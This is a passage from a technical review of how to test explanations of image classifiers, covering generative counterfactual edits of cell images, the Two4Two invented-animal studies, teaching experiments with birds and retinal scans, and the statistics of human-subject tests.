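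In place of style coordinates, DiffEx for microscopy uses learned directions. Small networks each learn a way to shift the code z:

z′ = z + α · M(z) / ‖M(z)‖

where M is the network for one direction and α the length of the step. To make the directions distinct, training compares the changes that they cause in different pictures and minimises

−log( Σ exp(s_same / τ) / Σ exp(s_other / τ) )

Here s_same is the similarity between the changes that one direction causes in two pictures, s_other is the similarity between changes from different directions, and τ is a constant. With one pair of each kind and τ = 0.5, the loss is 0 when both similarities are 0.5, and it falls to −1.6 when s_same rises to 0.9 and s_other falls to 0.1. In the second case, each direction has a consistent effect across pictures that differs from the effects of other directions, but it may still combine several biological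 changes.

The method then selects among these directions in much the same way as AttFind.

Bourou and colleagues applied it to breast cancer cells treated with latrunculin B, a drug that stops the protein actin from forming filaments. Of the three directions leading from "untreated" to "treated", one removed the cytoplasm and most of the cells, leaving a single nucleus in the centre. Another removed the cytoplasm but kept some nuclei. The third moved the nuclei closer together and weakened the red signal, which marks actin filaments. The drug should weaken this signal, so this is another positive control. The third direction also shows the problem of mixing, because we can't tell from the picture alone whether the classifier responds to the distance between the nuclei, the red signal or both.

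Bourou and colleagues describe related work in which researchers translated images of cells from one condition to another with a GAN or a diffusion model, without a classifier. One diffusion method converts an image of an untreated cell into a latent code, then generates the treated version from that code. These edits show how the conditions differ, which may be all a biologist needs, but not which of the differences a classifier uses.

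### Replacing a name with a measurement

If an edit moves nuclei closer together and fades the red, researchers can use software to measure two corresponding quantities in real images, the distance from each nucleus to its nearest neighbour and the average red intensity per cell. Two laboratories can then compare their results without agreeing on a word for the change, and averaging over thousands of cells can reveal a difference too small to see in any one cell.

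Suppose, for example, that a drug alters the Golgi apparatus, the part of the cell that sorts and packages proteins. Bourou and colleagues' second set of cell images is of this kind. It shows cells treated with nocodazole, and the differences are subtle. An edit seems to spread the Golgi apparatus over a larger part of the cell, but biologists can't agree on whether to call it "scattered", "swollen" or "loose". An analyst could proceed as follows:

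1. Define the quantity so that software can compute it, for example the area of all pixels in a cell whose Golgi stain is brighter than a fixed threshold.
2. Measure it in the edited pictures, to confirm that the edit increases this area and not just the brightness.
3. Measure it in real cells that played no part in training or in the search for directions.
4. Compare treated with untreated cells, using the average of each culture dish as one observation, because cells from the same dish are not independent.
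5. Test whether the classifier still separates the conditions among cells with similar areas.

Say the average area is 60 µm² in untreated cells and 90 µm² in treated ones, with standard deviations of 15 and 20. These numbers are invented. If the areas are normally distributed, the area alone separates the conditions with

AUROC = Φ((90 − 60) / √(15² + 20²)) = Φ(1.2) ≈ 0.88

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The claim is now specific enough to fail. If the two averages had been equal in the real cells, the edit would have shown a habit of the generator or the classifier and no effect of the drug.

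If the classifier reaches 0.98, the area, at 0.88, can't account for all of its performance, and the analyst should look for further attributes. DeGrave describes a similar gap for sex in retinal photographs. Researchers measured hand-designed features and found a few that differ between men and women, but these explained only part of the classifiers' performance, and nobody knows whether the classifiers use them.

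Measurements can also mislead. With a fixed threshold, brighter staining increases the measured area even if the Golgi apparatus has not changed, so the analyst should repeat the comparison with several thresholds and among cells of equal brightness. The analyst also needs to know what each colour represents. Bourou and colleagues call their nocodazole images the Golgi dataset but list its two colour channels as tubulin and DNA, neither of which marks the Golgi apparatus. Anyone who wanted to measure the Golgi area would have to clarify this first.

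A complete claim covers both the classifier and the real cells, for example, "Enlarging the Golgi area raises the classifier's output for 'treated', and this area is larger in treated cells from new experiments."

### Where each step can mislead

Studies of this kind select edits, describe what changed, explain how the change relates to the label, and test that explanation. An analyst can combine the safeguards below, which draw on the strengths and gaps of the three methods above.

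| Step | How it can mislead | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting edits | Clear, plausible and well-drawn changes survive, and strange ones disappear | Record why each edit was dropped, and show specialists a random sample of them |
| Describing the change | Readers who know the prediction find what they expect | Hide the prediction and the classifier, and randomise the order |
| Combining descriptions | An average can hide that only one reader saw the attribute | Report each reader's counts |
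| Explaining the connection | The literature can supply a plausible reason for either direction | Ask for the expected direction first, then count in the dataset |
| Testing on real images | The measured quantity follows staining, brightness or the patient's age | Fix the definition beforehand, use new images and compare similar cases |

Blinded reading takes specialists a lot of time. A model can name the attributes instead, as in DDxBasis, but its names still need a blinded check. At the pace of DeGrave and colleagues' dermatologists, two readers checking 100 pairs would each need two and a half hours, far less than the weeks it can take to train a generator.

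Lang and colleagues report some edits in which the experts could see the change in the animation but could neither describe it clearly nor explain it. If no measurement captures such a change either, the attribute stays unnamed, and an experiment is needed to find out whether other people can recognise it in new pictures.

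## Testing explanations with people when the attributes have no names

People who have no word for an attribute can still show they recognise it by picking it out in a new picture. *Explaining in Style* tested StylEx's attributes this way and also asked a second group of viewers to describe them in words, with good results in both tests. But viewers can recognise or describe a change without knowing how it affects the classifier, so a different experiment is needed to test whether they know this.

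### StylEx's two tests with viewers

In the matching test, online workers watched four short animations, each switching between a picture and its edited version. The two on the left showed the same style coordinate changing in two pictures. One of the two on the right showed that coordinate again, and the other showed a different one from the top six. Workers picked the one on the right that matched the pair on the left, so guessing would be right half the time. The table compares StylEx with a standard GAN whose coordinates came from the older selection method.

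| Classifier | StylEx | Standard GAN, older selection |
|---|---|---|
| Age of a face | 98.3% | 85.0% |
| Gender of a face | 96.0% | 78.3% |
| Cats/dogs | 93.3% | 65.0% |
| Healthy/sick leaves | 91.6% | 91.0% |

A high score means that each coordinate changes the same thing in different pictures and that people can tell the coordinates apart, but not that the coordinates affect the classifier's prediction. On pictures of leaves, viewers matched the older method's attributes about as well as StylEx's, although the older method's attributes rarely changed the prediction. The matching test was also not run on retinal photographs, where most viewers would have lacked the words to describe what changed.

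The test may also be too easy. If one animation changes the eyebrows and the other changes the lips, a worker only has to notice where something moves. A harder version would use two changes to the same region, such as larger pupils and rounder pupils.

In the second test, viewers watched four animations of one coordinate and described the most prominent change in one to four words. The test covered only human faces and cats and dogs, which lay people know well. The descriptions all had a word in common for all but one of StylEx's coordinates, compared with fewer than half of the older method's.

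The shared word often named only a part of the face. According to the supplement to *Explaining in Style*, all five viewers of one cat/dog coordinate mentioned ears, but they described them as longer, bigger, puffed up, moving or pricking up. Name agreement is perfect (H = 0 bits) if we count only the word "ears", but H rises to log2 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, the maximum for five viewers, if we count the five descriptions as different names. For another coordinate, two viewers wrote that the pupils grew or dilated and one wrote "pupil shape", so the answers don't show whether size or shape changed.

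The instructions for both tests covered only the animations, so a worker could get every answer right without knowing that a classifier was involved. All six viewers of one coordinate for the age classifier mentioned glasses, but some saw them grow and others saw them shrink. Nobody had to say whether glasses made the classifier's estimate older or younger.

### Invented animals with planted biases

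Testing whether people understand a classifier requires knowing what the classifier responds to, which is rarely possible with real photographs. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) therefore presents software that draws two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Each has four blocks for the spine and four for the legs, and one pair of legs sits further in on Peeky than on Stretchy. The software controls the leg position, the colour of the animal and the background, the shape of the blocks and the posture separately, so researchers can link any of them to the class. Participants also have no prior knowledge of these animals, whereas in Alqaraawi and colleagues' study of saliency maps, some participants started to reason about riding equipment when they looked at horses.

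In a first study, 30 people saw only pictures sorted by the classifier's output. Of these people, 83% recognised that the classifier used the leg position, but only 43% found a planted colour bias and 47% a planted rotation bias, which left plenty of room for an explanation method to do better.

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues used the software to compare explanation methods in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (2022). In their data, leg position determined the class except in a narrow middle range, where both animals were equally likely. Colour helped tell them apart in this range, because Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. Block shape correlated with leg position outside the range but added no information within it. Background and posture were unrelated to the class.

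A network doesn't necessarily learn every correlation in its training data, so Sixt and colleagues tested what theirs had learned by changing one factor at a time, redrawing the picture and comparing the logits.

| Factor changed | Predictions flipped | Median change in logit | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 |
| Colour of the animal | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 |
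| Bending of the spine | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 |

R² is the share of the variation in the logit changes that a linear relationship with the factor explains. Bending the spine flipped almost as many predictions as changing the block shape, but raised the logit about as often as it lowered it, so its R² is zero. Sixt and colleagues therefore counted leg position, colour and block shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant. This rule is sensible, but it marks participants wrong for correctly noticing that posture sometimes changes the output.

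### Sorted pictures, counterfactuals and concepts compared

Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people with academic degrees and randomly assigned each to one of three displays, all with the same number of images.

The sorted grid contained 50 ordinary pictures in five columns, from "very certain for Peeky" through "unsure" to "very certain for Stretchy". It used only the classifier's outputs, without any explanation method.

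**The counterfactual display** showed one animal per row, redrawn to give different outputs. The classifier was an invertible network, which means that it can also run backwards and turn activations into a picture. If φ is the network up to the activations z, and the logit is w · z + b, the edited picture is

x′ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

and the logit changes by exactly α(w · w). With w = (1, 2) and α = 0.5, it rises by 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. This design needs no separate generator, which could have introduced features of its own.

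For the concept display, Sixt and colleagues factorised the activations at a middle layer and kept the five concepts that correlated best with the logit. They showed example pictures of each concept with the corresponding regions highlighted.

After video tutorials and comprehension tests, participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. The table shows the share of correct answers among the 192 people whose responses Sixt and colleagues kept.

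| Attribute | Sorted grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Sixt and colleagues predicted that counterfactuals would beat the grid, but the overall difference was not significant (p = 0.44). People who saw counterfactuals did better on leg position and colour and worse on the background. These differences were significant after correction for multiple tests, but Sixt and colleagues had not planned the comparisons for individual attributes.

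The concept display misled people, who did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Of those who saw it, 81% thought the background mattered, while only 46% thought the leg position did. Many expected the display to highlight all of a relevant attribute every time. But a highlighted animal could mean that its colour, shape or posture mattered, and saliency maps have the same ambiguity. The concepts also correlated only weakly with the logit (0.21 to 0.34), so the result may reflect this set of concepts more than concept explanations in general.

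The counterfactual display had a subtler problem because its edits also changed the background. The average change was about 0.045 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for the animal's colour. Twenty-one participants mentioned the background change, and twelve of them concluded that the background was relevant. This risk is greater with unfamiliar images, because viewers may not know which of several small changes is a side effect.

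Many participants expected a relevant attribute to fit every picture. They dismissed colour because both animals appeared in both colours, and most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. Instructions for such a test should therefore include an example of an attribute that makes one class more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

Sixt and colleagues excluded people whose written answers showed serious misunderstanding or consisted of copied text. This removed 9 of 80 people from the grid group, 18 from the counterfactual group and 21 from the concept group. If those people would have scored badly, excluding them raised the scores for both explanation methods more than for the grid.

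### What carries over to real images

Sixt and colleagues argue that a method that does badly on the invented animals is unlikely to do well on natural images where several attributes occupy the same region. That seems reasonable, but a method that does well on the animals may still fail elsewhere. Photographs of retinas differ in many more ways than the ten factors in the software, so a sorted grid of them could be much harder to read, which would favour counterfactuals. But a GAN or diffusion model may introduce more side effects than an invertible network. It is hard to predict which would matter more.

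The study also tested only one combination of biases. A more noticeable colour bias, for example, might have removed the counterfactuals' advantage on that attribute.

More importantly for unnamed attributes, participants only had to judge five attributes named in the questionnaire, and didn't have to discover any others. When attributes have no names, the questions have to consist of pictures.

### Teaching people to tell classes apart

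Teaching experiments can test explanations without naming the attributes. People learn to distinguish classes with the help of explanations, then classify new images without that help. If the explanations direct learners to an attribute that separates the classes, the learners' accuracy should rise even if they can't name the attribute.

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) tested its explanations by using them to teach people to tell pairs of bird species apart. The method uses existing photographs instead of generating images. Given a photograph of each species, it finds the pair of regions for which replacing the first region's activations with the second's moves the classifier's output furthest towards the second species. Learners classified nine training pictures and saw the two regions highlighted after each mistake. They then classified five new pictures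 from memory.

Learners who had seen the counterfactual explanations were right 78.77% of the time, compared with 74.29% for those shown saliency maps and 71.09% for those told only that an answer was wrong. The counterfactuals beat plain feedback at a confidence level of 87% and saliency maps at 51%, both below the usual standard of 95%. The 26 participants, all graduate students in machine learning, each worked through about six pairs of species, which gave only about 800 test answers across all three conditions. Learners saw explanations only after mistakes, so the best learners saw few. In a follow-up with only nine people, who knew nothing about machine learning, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 72.4%.

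Learners in this experiment could also have relied on parts of the picture outside the highlighted regions. *SCOUT* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2020) therefore darkened everything else. People learning to tell two warblers apart reached 95% with the explanations. In the two control conditions, learners reached 60% with randomly chosen regions lit and 77% with the whole picture lit. The 77% is the fairer comparison, because lighting random regions can hide the features that learners need.

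The 95% came from a single pair of species. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) used 155 pairs and 25 online workers, and hid the species names because a name like "Red Headed Woodpecker" gives the answer away. Workers taught with Wang and Vasconcelos's method reached 77.4%, compared with 76.7% for Goyal and colleagues' method and 80.5% for the paper's own. The workers, pictures and procedures differed between the studies, but the drop from 95% shows how little a result on one pair of classes can be trusted. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much any of the three methods helped.

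Vandenhende and colleagues' method favours pairs of regions that show the same body part, such as two beaks. They repeated the test with the pictures where their method had the largest advantage in matching body parts. Accuracy was 82.1% with their explanations, but only 64.3% and 62.8% with the other two. This choice of pictures favoured their method, but the low scores suggest that learners get little from comparing one bird's wing with another's head. Editing a single picture avoids this problem because the part stays where it is.

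### Lay learners and medical images

All the birds in these experiments have parts that lay people can name. Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) came closer to an unfamiliar domain in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*. They taught online workers to sort cross-sectional scans of the retina into normal eyes, eyes with macular edema and eyes with fluid under the retina. Other tasks used five butterfly species and three Chinese characters. Workers saw 20 teaching images, then classified 20 new ones without feedback. Each condition had about 40 workers.

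Half of the conditions showed a heatmap along with the correct label. Half used images an algorithm had chosen instead of random ones. In the condition that combined both, the algorithm also gave priority to typical images with clear heatmaps.

| Teaching images and feedback | Butterflies | Retinal scans | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images, label only | 65.2% | 51.1% | 47.1% |
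| Random images, label and heatmap | 67.3% | 62.6% | 58.9% |
| Chosen images, label only | 65.0% | 64.6% | 51.9% |
| Chosen images, label and heatmap | 68.3% | 72.4% | 46.4% |

With random images, heatmaps raised accuracy on the retinal scans by more than 11 points, although few of these workers probably had words for what they saw. The scans suited heatmaps because they were all aligned the same way and had no confusing background. The gain on butterflies was only two points.

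Well-chosen teaching images helped with the retinal scans even without heatmaps. A teaching experiment must therefore give every group images from the same source, or researchers may mistake the effect of better examples for an effect of the explanation.

Random sequences of examples are safer than a fixed one for testing an explanation, because one bad example can't affect a whole group. With the Chinese characters, the algorithm showed every learner in a condition the same sequence, and when it also used heatmaps, the fourth picture was a very untypical character that nearly everyone got wrong. After Mac Aodha and colleagues replaced the network's measure of similarity with judgements from 51 people and rated the clarity of the heatmaps by hand, accuracy rose from 46.4% to 65.4%.

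All these studies score learners against the true class, not the classifier's output. Suppose a classifier recognises a disease by a mark that one hospital prints on its scans. A good explanation would highlight the mark, and learners would then do well on new scans from that hospital without learning anything about the disease. Testing them on scans from another hospital would reveal this. To find out whether people understand the classifier, researchers have to ask them to predict its answers, including the wrong ones.

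### Liking an explanation and learning from it

A simpler test is to ask people what they think of an explanation. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) collected about 633,000 ratings of explanations produced by 20 methods. Saliency maps got better ratings than explanations from concept bottleneck models on five of the six questions. But only 24 people gave these ratings, about 26,000 each on average, so the results reflect the tastes of a small group.

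Raters answered questions such as whether the explanation was easy to understand, whether people could trust it and whether it matched their own explanation of the class. None of the questions tested whether raters had learned anything about the classifier. Asking whether an explanation matches the rater's own can even penalise an accurate one. If a classifier recognises dogs by the sofa they lie on, a heatmap that highlights the sofa is correct, but few people would explain "dog" that way.

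Kazmierczak and colleagues also trained a model to predict the ratings, and they offer it as a cheap substitute for human judges, to be used alongside measures of faithfulness. A developer who relied on the predicted ratings alone would select explanations that look right to people, whether or not they are faithful to the classifier.

Other studies suggest that people's preferences are a poor guide to what they learn. Saliency maps, the format with the better ratings, only slightly improved people's predictions in Alqaraawi and colleagues' experiment. More directly, people in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study preferred longer explanations than the ones whose concepts they recognised best. In Sixt and colleagues' pilot studies, participants considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

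People's ratings of an explanation can also match how much they learn from it. Concept explanations did badly both in the ratings and in the experiment with invented animals, though the two studies displayed concepts very differently. Ratings are useful for finding displays that people consider confusing, but they can't replace a test with right and wrong answers.

### A combined test for an unfamiliar domain

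An analyst could combine these experiments into one test. Suppose a generator has revealed a change in images of drug-treated cells, the classifier responds to the change in the computational checks, and biologists can't agree on a word for it. The proposed test has four tasks.

| Task | Question | How to pass without understanding | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Which of two edits makes the same change as the examples? | Notice only where the picture changes | Let both edits change the same region by a similar amount |
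| Prediction | Which of two new cells did the classifier rate as more likely to be treated? | Know the biology | Include pairs where the classifier is wrong |
| Planted bias | Does this classifier respond to the change shown here? | Say yes every time | Make half of the changes irrelevant |
| Transfer | Is this cell treated or untreated? | Rely on a quirk of one laboratory's images | Use images from another laboratory |

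The matching task comes first, because people who can't recognise the change can't use it in the other tasks. Still pictures are better than animations if the final report will use still pictures. Participants also need the option to say they see no difference, and the analyst should count those answers separately.

**Prediction** requires participants to know whether the change raises or lowers the classifier's output. Those who only recognise the change will do no better than chance. Both cell images should be real, not generated, since people may learn to spot the marks of a generator. In about half of the pairs, the classifier should have rated the untreated cell higher, so that biological knowledge alone gives no advantage.

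**The planted bias** needs a second classifier, because nobody knows everything that the audited one responds to. The analyst could proceed as follows:

1. Choose an attribute without a common name, such as a faint texture, and add it to most of the training images of one class.
2. Train a classifier on these images, then change the attribute alone and confirm that the logit moves consistently in one direction, as with the colour of the invented animals.
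3. Choose an equal number of other changes that have no consistent effect on the logit.
4. Have someone who doesn't know about the bias run the explanation method on this classifier.
5. Show participants the resulting explanations, then individual changes in new pictures, and ask which of them the classifier responds to.

The fourth step matters because Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations often fail when users don't know what to look for. This task tests the explanation method, not the audited classifier. If people miss a planted bias that strongly affects the output, their failure to find a shortcut in the audited classifier is not reassuring.

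The **transfer** test comes after teaching, and people see no explanations during it. An answer here is correct if it matches the true treatment, so improvement on images from another laboratory suggests that people have learned a difference between the cells. If they improve only on images from the original laboratory, they may have learned a shortcut.

### The sorted grid as the baseline

Each task needs a comparison group that sees the sorted grid, with the same number of pictures, the same outputs and the same time to study them. The grid takes minutes to make, while a generator such as StylEx can take a week to train. If people learn as much from the grid, the generator has not helped them. Sixt and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Borowski and colleagues in which ordinary example images helped people understand a network's activations more than synthetic visualisations did.

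The transfer task should also include a group that sees only pictures and their correct labels. Without this group, the analyst could not tell how much people learn from the examples alone.

The test should include both lay people and specialists. Lay people have no expectations about the cells, so their results show whether the pictures alone convey the attribute. Specialists are usually the intended readers, and their training may help them notice a subtle change, but it may also lead them to answer from their knowledge of biology instead of the classifier's behaviour. In the prediction task, they would then score high on images the classifier gets right and below chance on images it gets wrong.

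Specialists and lay people should each have their own grid group. Comparing specialists who see explanations with lay people who see the grid would mix the effect of the explanations with the effect of training. Specialists are scarce, so each can answer more questions, while a lay group can include many people who answer a few each.

### How many correct answers exceed chance

Suppose one viewer answers 60 independent matching questions with two choices each. The expected share of correct answers from guessing is 0.5, with a standard error of

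√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.065

The usual 5% threshold is 1.96 standard errors above chance, at 0.5 + 1.96 × 0.065 ≈ 0.63, so the viewer needs 38 correct answers out of 60.

This is an approximation. The exact probability of getting 38 or more right by guessing is 2.6%. If the analyst tests only for scores above chance, 37 is enough (4.6%). A strict test in both directions requires 39. The analyst should choose one of these thresholds before collecting any answers.

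A viewer who can recognise the attribute 70% of the time has about a 90% chance of getting at least 38 right. At 60%, the chance is only about 35%. A score below 38 therefore doesn't prove that the attribute is unrecognisable.

The calculation requires independent answers. If ten viewers answer the same six questions, there are also 60 answers, but an easy question will be easy for all ten viewers. Suppose answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.2. The effective number of answers is then

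60 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2) ≈ 21

and the threshold rises to about 71%. It is better to use 60 different pairs of pictures than to show a few pairs to many people. If several viewers answer several questions each, the analysis has to allow for differences between viewers as well as between questions.

Beating the grid takes far more data than beating chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 75% to 80%, each group needs about 1,090 independent answers:

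(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

This helps explain why Goyal and colleagues could not establish a difference between counterfactuals and saliency maps with about 800 answers in total. Such numbers are affordable with lay participants; Sixt and colleagues put the cost of comparing one explanation method with the grid at about £1,400. With only a few specialists, an analyst can usually detect only large differences and should report the range of effects consistent with the data.

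### Reading the four results together

The tasks are most informative when their results differ. Suppose 20 lay participants and 6 pathologists take the test. The table shows their average scores, which are invented for this example. Chance is 50% in every task.

| Task | Lay, grid | Lay, edits | Pathologists, grid | Pathologists, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 58% | 86% | 66% | 91% |
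| Prediction | 61% | 62% | 64% | 78% |
| Planted bias | 55% | 57% | 57% | 60% |
| Transfer | 60% | 61% | 70% | 71% |

Both groups recognise the attribute from the edits, but lay people predict the classifier's output no better with edits than with the grid, so the high matching scores alone don't show that the explanation works. Lay people may not have understood which direction of the change moves the output towards "treated". The analyst could check this by labelling the direction more clearly and repeating the task with new participants.

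The pathologists seem to predict the classifier's output better with the edits, though six people are too few to be sure. Their transfer score barely changes, so it shows no sign that they have learned anything new about the cells. The attribute may be a shortcut in the original laboratory's images, or it may be too weak in other images to help. Measuring it in those other images, as with the area of the Golgi apparatus, could distinguish these two possibilities.

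Neither group found the planted bias much more often with the edits than with the grid, so the method could also have missed attributes that the audited classifier uses. The analyst can report that pathologists recognise the unnamed change, but not that the classifier has no other shortcuts.
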